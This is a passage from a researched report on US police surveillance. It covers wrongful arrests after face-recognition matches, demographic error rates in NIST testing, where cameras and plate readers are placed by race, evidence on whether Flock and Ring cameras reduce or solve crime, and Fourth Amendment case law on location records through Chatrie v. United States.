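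She was arrested in 2021 but added to the ACLU's list only in 2026, which suggests that recent arrests may take years to surface. The list then had 14 people, most of them Black. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives a lower figure of at least nine as of March. New York police deny making any false arrests based on face matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. None of these totals can give an error rate without a count of police searches.

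A Kentucky case brings the total to at least 15. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. His lawsuit alleges that Detective Ryan Kilmer relied on facial recognition alone, although a match is only a lead under department policy. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed on November 6, 2026, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw good reason to think Kilmer would not have got his warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

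## Do cameras and their errors fall more heavily on some groups?

Most of the 14 people on the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests after a face match are Black, but the list is too short to show why. The software may confuse Black faces more often, police may run more searches for Black suspects, or police galleries may hold more Black faces. A driver's race has no effect on how software reads a plate, so any racial disparity from plate readers would depend on where the cameras stand and whom police stop after an alert.

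### Early tests of face software

The best-known early study, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. It found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The study did not test facial recognition, which is a different task, and software can do one well and the other badly. People nevertheless often cite it as evidence about police face searches.

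NIST tested face recognition algorithms and published a report in December 2019 comparing their error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups, according to the agency's announcement, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019).

The Security Industry Association (2020), the vendors' trade group, read the same report more favorably. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* says the report showed that facial recognition worked much better across racial groups than the public had been told. It adds that NIST named six suppliers whose search software had no detectable differences in false positives, and that error rates for one-to-one verification were generally below 1%.

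The evidence from the six suppliers suggests that unequal errors are not inevitable. The low error rates in verification are less reassuring for police work, because small differences between groups add up over the many comparisons in a search.

### What NIST finds now

The leading face recognition algorithms are very accurate but still generally make more errors on some demographic groups than others, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated December 2025). The differences between groups are much larger for false matches than for missed ones. False matches are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though some algorithms are exceptions.

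To measure this, NIST compared about 858,000 visa-like photographs with border-crossing photographs of roughly 350,000 people. It divided the people into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth. The records don't include ethnicity, so region of birth is a rough substitute, and the results may not apply exactly to Black or Asian Americans.

With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery produced false candidates about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. NIST doesn't name either algorithm on the slide.

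The figure of 200 partly reflects the makeup of the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore had over three times as many chances to falsely match someone else from the same group. If most false matches occur within a group, adjusting for group size reduces the ratio to about 60 per comparison. That difference is still large, and police behavior can't explain it because the algorithm and threshold were the same for everyone.

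Since 2019, some developers have reduced the differences, and some search algorithms now keep their false-alarm rates fairly stable. NIST publishes measures of inequality for each algorithm, such as the worst-off group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. A police department could look up a product before signing a contract, if the vendor submitted the same version for testing.

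### Why one threshold treats groups differently

If two strangers from one group tend to get higher similarity scores than two strangers from another, the same threshold will produce more false matches in the first group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says this can happen when developers train an algorithm on too few faces from a group. It can happen even with excellent photographs.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives an example for men aged 20 to 35, using one algorithm at one threshold. The software falsely matched pairs of Polish men about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs of Ghanaian men about once in 1,550. It was right in more than 99.9% of comparisons between strangers in both groups, but it falsely matched Ghanaian men about 15 times as often.

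Now suppose that police search for each man in a gallery of 1,000 other men from his own country. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/24,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.04 for the Polish man

1 − (1 − 1/1,550)^1,000 ≈ 0.48 for the Ghanaian man

or about 4% and 48%. The gallery size is invented, and real police galleries are mixed, but the example shows how a difference that looks trivial in one comparison can decide whether a search produces an innocent suspect.

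NIST recommends setting the threshold to suit the group with the highest false-match rate. This would protect people in that group, but the software would also miss more genuine matches, including among people who already had few false ones. Using a different threshold for each group would avoid some of these missed matches, but most systems can't adjust the threshold to the person in the picture.

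Missed matches have different causes from false matches, and some are easier to fix. A camera may underexpose dark skin or catch a tall person at a bad angle, and better lighting or a better position would help. False match rates differ more between groups than missed match rates do, and false matches do more harm to innocent people. In a criminal investigation, a missed match benefits the person who committed the crime, whereas a false match can put someone else in jail.

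### Who is in the gallery

The makeup of the gallery can increase or reduce the effect of the software's errors. NIST gives an invented example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which women falsely match other women once in 100,000 comparisons and men falsely match other men once in 10 million. Multiplying each rate by the number of people gives

20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2 false matches per search for a woman

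80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008 false matches per search for a man

Women make up a fifth of this gallery but have 25 times as many false matches as men. If police added more women to the gallery, the gap would widen.

The same arithmetic applies to a gallery of booking photographs. If police have arrested a disproportionate number of Black people in a county, its gallery will contain more Black faces for a Black suspect to resemble. Even an algorithm with the same error rate for every race would then produce more false matches for Black people, and one with a higher error rate for Black faces would produce more still. If police also run more searches for Black suspects, the number of false matches rises further.

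Many police searches have no threshold, so they return candidates even when the person isn't in the gallery. An investigator then has to reject every candidate. Grother notes that people are particularly bad at comparing faces from a group they aren't used to seeing, so human review may introduce unequal errors of its own.

Errors in live facial recognition mostly harm bystanders, because almost no one who passes the camera is on the watch list. If the software more often mistakes women or Asian people for someone on the list, more of them will trigger alerts when they are not on it.

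### Do the differences persist in poor images?

NIST measured differences in error rates between groups mainly with good photographs, and critics say its tests are too far from street conditions. The agency replies that false match rates differ between groups even in good photographs. Poor image quality may make the differences larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm.

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026) tested whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, using synthetic and real faces. It measured one system's false-match rates on real photographs relative to the median.

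| Group | False-match rate (median = 1) |
|---|---|
| Indian | 2.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 2.1 |
| East Asian | 1.2 |
| Black | 1.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 1.0 |
| Latino | 0.7 |
| White | 0.3 |

The highest false-match rate was nearly nine times the lowest, even though Black faces were at the median. Women's rate was 2.5 times men's. Across seven open systems, the highest group's rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest group's in ordinary photographs, and 3.2 to 3.9 times at security-camera quality. Poor image quality therefore slightly widened differences that already existed here.

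The researchers also examined *likelihood ratios*, which forensic examiners use to express the strength of a match. A ratio of 100 means that a score is 100 times as likely if the two pictures show the same person as if they show different people. When the researchers converted scores to ratios the same way for everyone, the ratios were too high for Indian and Black faces and too low for White ones. A court could hear overstated evidence against a Black defendant even if the examiner followed the procedure correctly.

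The size of this effect depended on the photographs. In one collection of real faces, the ratios differed between groups by a factor of roughly 6 to 15, depending on the software. In another, the factor was only about 2.

### Where street cameras stand

Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, trained software to spot cameras in 1.6 million Google Street View images from 16 cities, and people checked its detections. In the ten American cities, cameras appeared in 0.2% of images from areas where 10% of residents belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and in 0.38% of images from areas where half did. The rate rose until the minority share reached about 60% and then leveled off.

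This pattern persisted after Sheng and colleagues adjusted for zoning and for differences between cities. Zoning matters because commercial, industrial and mixed-use areas have more cameras than residential ones. By their coefficients, the adjustments shrink the gap between a 10% and a 50% minority area from about 0.18 to 0.13 percentage points, so these factors seem to explain roughly a quarter of it. The researchers did not adjust for crime, and they say the cause is unclear.

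Three of the same researchers were on a later team that did adjust for crime and got a quite different result. *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities* (Dahir, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) covered the same ten cities and accounted for reported crime, zoning, household income, home values and vacant housing, among other factors. After these adjustments, neighborhoods with more Black residents had fewer cameras than comparable ones. Cameras were most common in racially diverse neighborhoods, and diversity was more strongly related to cameras than crime was.

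The number of cameras also tended to rise when white residents moved into neighborhoods that had been mostly non-white. Dahir and colleagues suspect that the newcomers were using cameras to watch people they saw as outsiders. This is possible, but street images don't show who installed a camera or why. New apartment buildings and shops, which often come with cameras, might produce a similar pattern.

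Adjusting for crime can also hide part of what the researchers want to measure. Police record more crime where they patrol more and where residents report more, and both may depend on a neighborhood's racial makeup. To address this, Dahir and colleagues repeated the analysis with violent crime and car theft, which people report more consistently, and the results barely changed.

Both studies count cameras on buildings, poles and streetlights regardless of who owns them, so they provide little information about police cameras in particular. In New York, Amnesty International found more surveillance cameras in parts of Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx with a higher share of non-white residents, according to a brief by the Innocence Project and Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law. This finding is also a correlation and, as described there, doesn't separate the effect of race from that of crime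 or land use.

### Where plate readers stand

The best evidence on plate readers comes from Hampton Roads, the coastal region of Virginia that includes Norfolk. In November 2025 a federal judge unsealed the locations of 614 Flock cameras there. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) compared the locations with census data and found more cameras in Black and poor neighborhoods.

Majority-Black census tracts in Hampton Roads had four times as many Flock cameras as majority-white ones, according to WHRO's *Flock cameras in Hampton Roads surveil Black communities more intensely* (2026). Eight of the ten tracts with the most cameras were majority Black. High-poverty areas had more than twice as many cameras as low-poverty ones. In Chesapeake and Virginia Beach, the region's two largest cities, almost all the majority-white tracts had none.

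The contrast in Norfolk is smaller when comparing only whether tracts have any cameras. According to the Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, 72% of majority-Black tracts had at least one, compared with 51.5% of majority-white tracts. Many white neighborhoods are also under surveillance, though usually by fewer cameras.

Steve Drew, the police chief in Newport News, told WHRO that he has limited money and has to put cameras where violence is more likely. He also said that residents of those areas seem to support the technology. Flock declined to comment on the study.

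Keener replies that crime data reflect earlier decisions about where to police, so using them to place cameras can repeat old biases. His study is descriptive and doesn't test either explanation. A better test would compare Black and white tracts with similar rates of a crime that police nearly always learn about, such as homicide, and similar amounts of through traffic.

Even if crime explained the location of every camera, residents would bear the same burden. Someone who lives in one of these tracts may pass a camera on every trip to work or the grocery store. But the number of cameras is only a rough measure of that burden, because a plate reader on a main road also records commuters from richer suburbs, and a map of cameras can't show how many scans are of local people.

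Reports from other cities describe similar patterns. The same brief cites an ACLU of Oklahoma finding that Tulsa had put its Flock cameras only in majority-Black and Hispanic neighborhoods. Before Flock's expansion, plate-reader records from Oakland and Boston also pointed to heavier scanning in Black and lower-income areas, according to Privacy SOS's *Oakland police are using high-tech tool to monitor black people's driving habits*. These simple comparisons don't adjust for crime, and most come from groups that oppose the cameras.

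### Whom police stop after a plate alert

Oak Park, Illinois, a Chicago suburb, is one of the few places with public figures on the race of drivers police stopped after a Flock alert. In a May analysis, the Village of Oak Park (2024) reported that Black drivers accounted for 76% of the stops and nearly 100% of the mistaken ones.

Black drivers made up 53% of all the drivers Oak Park police stopped in 2022, according to the state's traffic-stop report. Their share of stops after Flock alerts was clearly higher. All traffic stops are a better basis for comparison than Oak Park's population, which is about 19% Black, because many drivers on its roads live elsewhere. The comparison is still imperfect, since ordinary traffic stops may themselves reflect bias.

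Many of Oak Park's mistaken stops came from outdated stolen-car records, not misread plates. If Black owners had their cars stolen more often, or if police were slower to clear the theft records on their cars, Black drivers would be stopped more often on suspicion of stealing their own cars.

Officers' choices could also contribute. According to the village's analysis, an officer can look up information about a car's registered owner before making a stop, which creates an opportunity for bias but doesn't prove that any occurred. To separate these explanations, Oak Park would need to record the driver's race for every alert, including those that officers ignored. The village had only eight readers, so the number of stops is probably small, and a few stops could noticeably change the percentages.

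### Facial recognition and arrests

Little research connects police use of facial recognition to arrests by race. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, urge officials to examine the separate roles of social conditions, department policy and officers' discretion before adopting the technology widely. Two of them, Johnson and Johnson (2023), later summarized the results for a general audience in *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart*, writing that police agencies that use automated facial recognition disproportionately arrest Black people.

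The researchers believe that the causes include too few Black faces in training data, officers' excessive trust in the software, and officers' own biases. All three are plausible, but an association between agencies' technology and their arrests doesn't show which of them is responsible, or whether facial recognition is responsible at all. Departments that choose to buy it may be larger, have more money for surveillance, or already police Black neighborhoods more heavily.

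The article's title also goes further than current tests support. The leading algorithms can tell Black people apart very well in good photographs, though many still make more false matches among Black people than among white people. Most arrests don't begin with a face search, so even a very biased algorithm could account for only part of a racial gap in a department's total arrests. A more direct study would follow individual searches and record the race of the person in the picture, the candidates the algorithm returned, any arrest and whether the charges held up.

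### Doorbells and neighborhood posts

The street-view studies leave out doorbell cameras, which are usually too small to see from a passing car. If Dahir and colleagues are right that some white residents use cameras to watch outsiders, the pattern might be stronger on doorsteps, where each household decides for itself whether to install a camera, but this can't be tested with their data.

Residents who use Ring's Neighbors app also choose which clips to post and whom to describe as suspicious. Their choices could produce a racial pattern in the posts even if the cameras recorded everyone equally and the software made no mistakes. Counting the people of each race in the posts would not prove bias. A researcher would also need to know who else had come to those doors and behaved similarly without appearing in a post.

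## Do the cameras prevent or solve crime?

License plate readers probably reduce car theft somewhat, mostly in places that have a lot of it. The evidence is much weaker that they reduce other crimes or help police solve many cases that would otherwise go unsolved. Outside checks did not support Ring's early claim that its doorbells cut burglaries by more than half.

Cameras might deter a crime, lead to an arrest, or help police clear a case, recover a stolen car or find a missing person. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a camera that deterred every thief would never help solve a theft. Police "clear" a case when they arrest someone, or when they can't go further for a reason such as the suspect's death. In South Dakota, police made slightly fewer arrests for vehicle theft in 2025 than the year before, but the clearance rate rose from 12% to 16% because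 thefts fell by 27%, according to figures in KORN Radio's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*.

### Ordinary surveillance cameras

Researchers have studied closed-circuit television (CCTV) far longer than plate readers. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 40 years of studies and found that cameras reduced crime by about 13% on average compared with comparison areas. The largest and most consistent reductions were in parking lots, and crime also fell significantly in residential areas.

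Cameras worked better when someone actively watched the feeds. Scientific American's *Do Video Doorbells Really Prevent Crime?* says the review found no significant reduction in crime from systems that nobody actively monitored, which include most doorbell cameras. Crime Prevention Victoria, an Australian government body, adds that other ways of making crime harder may work better and cost local councils less.

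The CCTV results are only a rough guide to how well plate readers work. A camera in a parking lot can film the theft itself, and the thief can often see the camera, whereas a plate reader usually photographs the car somewhere else.

### Plate readers on patrol cars

The strongest trials of plate readers are more than a decade old and tested readers mounted on patrol cars. In 2010, Cynthia Lum and colleagues chose 30 small areas of Fairfax County and Alexandria, Virginia, where car theft was common, and randomly assigned 15 to patrols with readers and the rest to normal policing. Over the next 30 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in car theft or overall crime, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of program evaluations. Only four officers carried out the patrols, about half an hour at a time.

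*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2012) reports a larger trial on 117 routes in Mesa where thieves often drove stolen cars. A special squad patrolled 45 routes with license plate readers and another 45 while checking plates by hand. The other 27 got only ordinary patrols. Because the same squad worked both sets of 45, the trial could separate the effect of the readers from the effect of extra police. The readers produced more arrests and more recovered cars, but car theft did not fall.

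A 2013 analysis of the Mesa patrols found less drug crime in the following weeks on routes where officers used license plate readers. But Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a critical review by a libertarian think tank, points out that drug crime rose on the routes where officers checked plates by hand. Some of the drug crime may have moved there from the reader routes. Car thefts fell in the weeks after the manual patrols, but not after the patrols with readers.

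CrimeSolutions rates plate readers "Ineffective" because of the Virginia and Mesa trials. That rating is fair for a few officers driving around with readers for a few weeks, but thieves could not easily tell which streets those officers were on. Small trials with few crimes can also miss a real effect. After a later test with 785 patrols at 33 suburban hot spots, the researchers called for longer studies in places with more crime, according to CEBCP's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*, a university database of policing research.

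### Fixed plate readers

Fixed license plate readers scan a road all day, so they could work better than readers on patrol cars. But they are harder to test, because cities choose where to put them and usually take other steps against crime at the same time.

Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied nearly 100 fixed readers in one large city, which Reason Foundation identifies as Charlotte, North Carolina. Police solved more car theft and robbery cases in the areas with the most cameras, but once the researchers accounted for differences between the cases, they could no longer distinguish the improvement from chance. In a 2017 study of police roadblocks with plate readers in Buffalo, New York, a simple before-and-after comparison showed a decrease in violent crime, but a comparison adjusted for the season showed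 an increase.

Police in Atlantic City, New Jersey, which is on an island, put license plate readers on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology*, found that shootings, car thefts and property crime fell afterward, though violent crime as a whole did not. The city had started another anti-crime program in the same month, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

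The best evidence so far is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists who used to be police officers. Flock gave them the month each of 216 police agencies switched on its first camera. They compared the change in car theft at each agency with the change at about 1,800 agencies of similar size, which removes the effect of national trends. They write in City Journal that car theft fell about 11% in the first year relative to the comparison agencies. The effect was largest where car theft had been worst, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). Flock says it did not fund the research or influence the results.

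Mourtgos and Adams point out that other property crime did not fall as much at the same agencies, which is consistent with the cameras reducing car theft. But a police campaign against car theft would produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that departments often buy cameras as part of one. Clearances for car theft rose about 16%, and that rise began before the agencies switched on the cameras. Some of the 11% drop in car theft may therefore be due to a campaign rather than the cameras.

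A 16% rise is also small in absolute terms. It would lift the 2023 national clearance rate for car thefts from 8.2% to about 9.5%. The cameras did not detectably increase the share of stolen cars that owners got back, though the recovered cars typically came back about six hours sooner. Many stolen cars never pass a working camera, and when one does, an officer has to be free to respond.

A larger study, the National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers*, enrolled 93 agencies in 27 states and might have helped to settle this question. The institute lists the project as completed in June 2024 but lists no publications from it.

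### Cities that switched the cameras off

If cameras prevent car theft, thefts should rise when a city removes them. Denver's Flock contract expired at the end of March 2026, and car thefts in April were 29% lower than a year earlier, according to *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (Auto Buzz Today, 2026). But thefts were already falling across Colorado, and were down 35% at midyear, according to *Colorado auto theft down 35 percent at midyear* (Kiowa County Press, 2026). Denver's drop was therefore slightly smaller than the state's, although one month of data is weak evidence.

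*Richmond Cut Its Crime Cameras*, from the advocacy site Garry's List, makes the opposite claim, that car thefts in Richmond, California, rose 33% after the city cut its cameras. Its before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as Denver's. A proper study would compare many cities that dropped their cameras in different months with similar cities that kept them. Enough cities have now canceled or paused their contracts that such a study is probably possible.

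### The police case for plate readers

Police have good examples of cameras helping to solve crimes, including the Brown University case. The City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Police Using New Technology* describes an August 2024 case in which a plate reader alerted officers to a suspect's car. A drone then filmed the suspects breaking into a vehicle and followed them through the city, so officers could arrest all three without a chase. Without the alert, police would probably have arrived after the thieves had left.

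Police departments also cite totals. Denver police credited Flock with 352 arrests and the recovery of 39 firearms and more than 250 stolen vehicles, CBS News reports. By February 2026, the city counted more than 400 cars and 60 firearms recovered, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Such totals can be too low. Police in the small city of Piedmont, California, made 24 arrests directly from plate-reader alerts in 2025, but that figure excludes arrests in which officers used the cameras during a later investigation (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) reports that a deputy chief in Columbus, Ohio, told reporters police would solve fewer crimes without the cameras.

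A police department cannot tell how many extra cases its cameras helped it solve by counting the cases in which it used them, because it might have solved some of those anyway. Suppose a department uses plate readers in 40 of the cases it solves in a year. If detectives could have solved 30 of those with witnesses, phone records or fingerprints, the cameras added 10. More than one company can also claim credit for the same case, as Flock and Ring both did after the Brown shooting.

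Detectives in Atlanta may be using cameras in cases they would have solved anyway. The head of the Atlanta Police Foundation told a city council committee in May 2026 that the city's major homicide cases were "mostly all solved through the camera network". The number of cameras that police can view directly grew from 3,300 in November 2021 to 28,626 in July 2026. But Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) used FBI data and found little change in the share of crimes police cleared.

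| Crime in Atlanta | Cleared in 2021 | Cleared in 2025 | Range, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 53.4% | 48.0% | 48.0–61.9% |
| Robbery | 25.5% | 25.4% | 25.4–28.8% |
| Burglary | 10.7% | 11.6% | 10.6–12.3% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 9.9% | 10.2% | 3.9–10.2% |
| Theft from a vehicle | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.4–2.8% |

The police chief has claimed a much higher homicide clearance rate of 77.55% for 2025, and the department did not explain the difference. Without a comparison city, it is unclear whether Atlanta's rates would have fallen without the cameras. Still, if the cameras were helping police solve most of the homicides they could not have solved before, the rate should have risen noticeably.

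Drops in crime are hard to attribute to cameras for the same reason. In 2024 San Francisco's mayor credited the city's first 100 plate readers with helping to sustain a 33% drop in property crime, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco's New Public Safety Camera Technology Delivering Early Results*. *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), by the advocacy group GrowSF, shows that break-ins had already started falling sharply in September 2023, when the city began targeting organized theft crews. In Aurora, Colorado, vehicle thefts fell by nearly 70% between 2022 and 2025, and the City of Aurora (2026) credits plate readers along with drones, hot-spot policing, community programs and a looser policy on car chases.

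Some police figures have a simpler problem, which is that they contradict each other. Police in Eugene, Oregon, said plate readers helped them recover stolen cars 30% faster, according to Right Now Oregon's *Eugene police say license plate readers cut stolen car recovery times* (2025). They said the average recovery took 15.3 hours, down from nearly 50 the year before, but that would be a drop of about 70%. The 15.3 hours may have been the time saved, which would match the 30%.

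### Flock's national estimates

In February 2024 Flock claimed that its technology helped solve 10% of all reported crime in the United States, or over 700,000 crimes a year (Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024)). Two Flock employees wrote the study, according to IPVM's *Flock exploiting the use of academics in study, reports 404 Media*. They consulted two outside academics, one of whom, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later questioned how Flock had done the study. Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime…* reports that he would have handled it very differently if he had known more.

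Flock's newer estimate is more careful. For *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), the company surveyed nearly 700 customer agencies and concluded that its products assisted in 20% of the cases customers cleared in 2025. It weighted the answers by each agency's actual caseload, so a large city counted for more than a small town. But the 20% comes from 307 agencies that estimated the share themselves, and agencies that like the product may have been more willing to answer.

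The newer survey undercuts the older claim. Flock says that its customers' areas account for a little over 40% of national crime. If police there clear cases at about the national rate, 20% of their cleared cases would be roughly

0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08

or 8% of all *cleared* cases in the country. Flock itself says that police never solve most reported crimes, so this would be less than about 4% of *reported* crime. The company had claimed 10% two years earlier, when it had fewer customers.

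Flock also estimates that it helped find about 10,000 missing people in 2025, with a range of 8,000 to 19,600. The range accounts only for the uncertainty from which agencies were sampled, not for any that overstated Flock's role. Many missing people come home on their own. The cameras are probably most valuable when someone is in immediate danger and has left in a known car, but the survey doesn't include a count of such cases.

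### Ring's burglary figures

Ring's best-known evidence came from Wilshire Park in Los Angeles, where it installed about 40 doorbells in 2015. The next March, Ring announced that burglaries had fallen 55% compared with surrounding neighborhoods. Ring would not give MIT Technology Review its data or methods. A later police analysis covering ten months found a 21% decline, and by 2017 the neighborhood had more burglaries than in any of several previous years, according to Pixel Envy's *The Verge Delivers a Bad Article About Amazon's Ring*.

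There were good reasons to doubt the 55% figure from the start. The LAPD (2016) said the pilot followed a spike in burglaries, and a spike usually subsides on its own. The police also stressed that no home with a doorbell had been burgled in the first six months. But if 2% of homes are burgled in a year, an invented but plausible rate, we would expect 0.4 burglaries among 40 homes in six months, so zero would be the most likely result with or without doorbells.

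Later checks also found little evidence that Ring cameras reduce crime. CNET compared property crime in the year before and the year after three early police partnerships and found minimal impact, according to Techdirt's *Ring Continues To Insist Its Cameras Reduce Crime*. NBC News interviewed 40 partner agencies, and one said burglaries had begun falling before it joined, according to Boing Boing's *Ring does not fight crime, say cops in 8 states* (2020). Police in Cape Coral, Florida, did credit the cameras, because burglars they had arrested said they looked for them, according to Android Central's *Police say Ring cameras aren't as useful for law enforcement*. Those burglars may have targeted nearby houses instead.

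### How many scans match a hot list

The *hit rate*, the share of scanned vehicles that match a hot list, was below 1% in Norfolk in March 2026. Oakland's looks much higher, at 6.4%. A November 2025 snapshot of the Oakland Police Department's *Oakland CA PD* page shows 92,964 hits and 1,450,058 detected vehicles in 30 days.

The Oakland figure is probably misleading, because a wanted car can produce a new hit at every camera it passes, while the vehicle count may include each car only once. If the city's 293 cameras each made about 5,500 scans a day, Flock's national average, they would have made about 48 million scans in 30 days, and only 0.2% would have been hits. Either way, police had more alerts than they could handle. Oakland had about 1.1 million in 2025 and left its stolen-vehicle alerts off because it lacked the staff to respond, according to Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many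 Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026).

Police plate readers in Los Angeles scanned plates 210.5 million times in August and September 2025, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, which draws on the police inspector general's report. Police tracked 5,911 different plates and took no action on 4,575 of them. They recovered 337 stolen cars and made 74 arrests, or about one recovered car for every 625,000 scans and one arrest for every 2.8 million. Officers also accepted as accurate 161 alerts for cars that turned out not to be stolen.

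These numbers matter for proportionality, meaning whether the benefit justifies recording everyone who drives past, because they show that nearly all the records concern people police aren't looking for. Those records can still be useful, since a historical search can find a car that never triggered an alert, such as the Brown gunman's. The San Diego Police Department (2025) similarly argues that a plate that seems ordinary today may matter later.

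That argument could justify keeping any record forever, so a city would need to know how often old records help. It could sample solved cases and note how old the decisive record was and whether detectives could have found the car another way. Flock says that over 90% of searches without a full plate look back a week or less, but that figure includes searches that found nothing, so it doesn't show how often old records help.

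## When do police need a warrant to search camera records?

As of early December 2026, police in most of the United States can search license plate records without a warrant. The Supreme Court has never ruled on plate readers. Lower courts have mostly held that looking up where a car has been is not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. A federal judge in Oklahoma disagreed in October 2026, and a judge in Alabama rejected her reasoning the next month. Some states add their own rules by statute.

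Almost every case depends on whether a query of camera records is a "search", which in constitutional law usually means a government intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If it is, police generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause and limit what officers may look for. Otherwise, the Fourth Amendment lets officers run the query without a warrant or any suspicion of a crime.

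### From a hidden beeper to phone records

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a container of chemicals and used it to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a trip that anyone could have watched. But the Court left open the possibility that different principles might apply if police ever became able to keep any citizen under constant surveillance.

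In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it remotely for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled against them because attaching the device was a trespass. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that tracking someone for that long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that tailing a car for weeks had once been so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, so people had good reason not to expect it.

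A majority of the Supreme Court adopted that view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of store robberies had obtained phone-company records showing Timothy Carpenter's location about 101 times a day. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that phones go indoors with their owners, that the company keeps records on everyone, and that police can trace a person's past movements even if they didn't suspect that person at the time. The Court also declined to apply the *third-party doctrine*, under which people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank.

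The majority in Carpenter said its ruling did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras, and Flock Safety relies on that statement. *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*, which sets out the company's legal argument, also describes Carpenter as a ruling about 127 days of data. One phone company did hand over that much, but the holding covered seven days.

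The ruling closest to a camera network case concerned aerial photography in Baltimore. In 2020 a police contractor flew planes that photographed about 90% of the city every second during daylight. People appeared as single dots, too coarse to recognize. In June 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and three other states, ruled 8 to 7 that looking through the photographs was a search. The majority reasoned that police could identify a person by following a dot back to a house or forward to a street camera. The planes didn't fly at night, but the majority thought police could reconnect one day's tracks with the next.

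The Supreme Court addressed phone records again on June 29, 2026, in a case about a 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union. Police had no suspect, so they got a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. About two hours of this data led police to Okello Chatrie.

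In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Only five of the six justices in the majority signed Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result through property law, treating the location record as Chatrie's own papers. That reasoning would offer little protection to a driver whose movements a police camera had recorded.

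The government had argued that two hours was too short a time to matter. Kagan answered that even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that the Fourth Amendment has never exempted brief searches. She reasoned that letting an officer pick any two hours from a complete record makes the search more convenient but no less intrusive. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid.

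### The mosaic theory

Lawyers call the idea behind Jones the *mosaic theory*. Under this theory, police observations that are not searches individually can become a search when combined. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set it out in 2010, at an earlier stage of the same case. A car's movements over a month, taken together, are private in practice even though each trip was public, because a stranger who might see the car outside a hospital on a Monday would not see everywhere else it goes that month.

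The mosaic theory fits license plate records well, as the imaginary Subaru's month of sightings showed, but it is much harder to say how much data police can collect before they need a warrant. In Chatrie, Kagan listed the problems with a time limit. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30? Would a federal agency and a state agency each get six hours?

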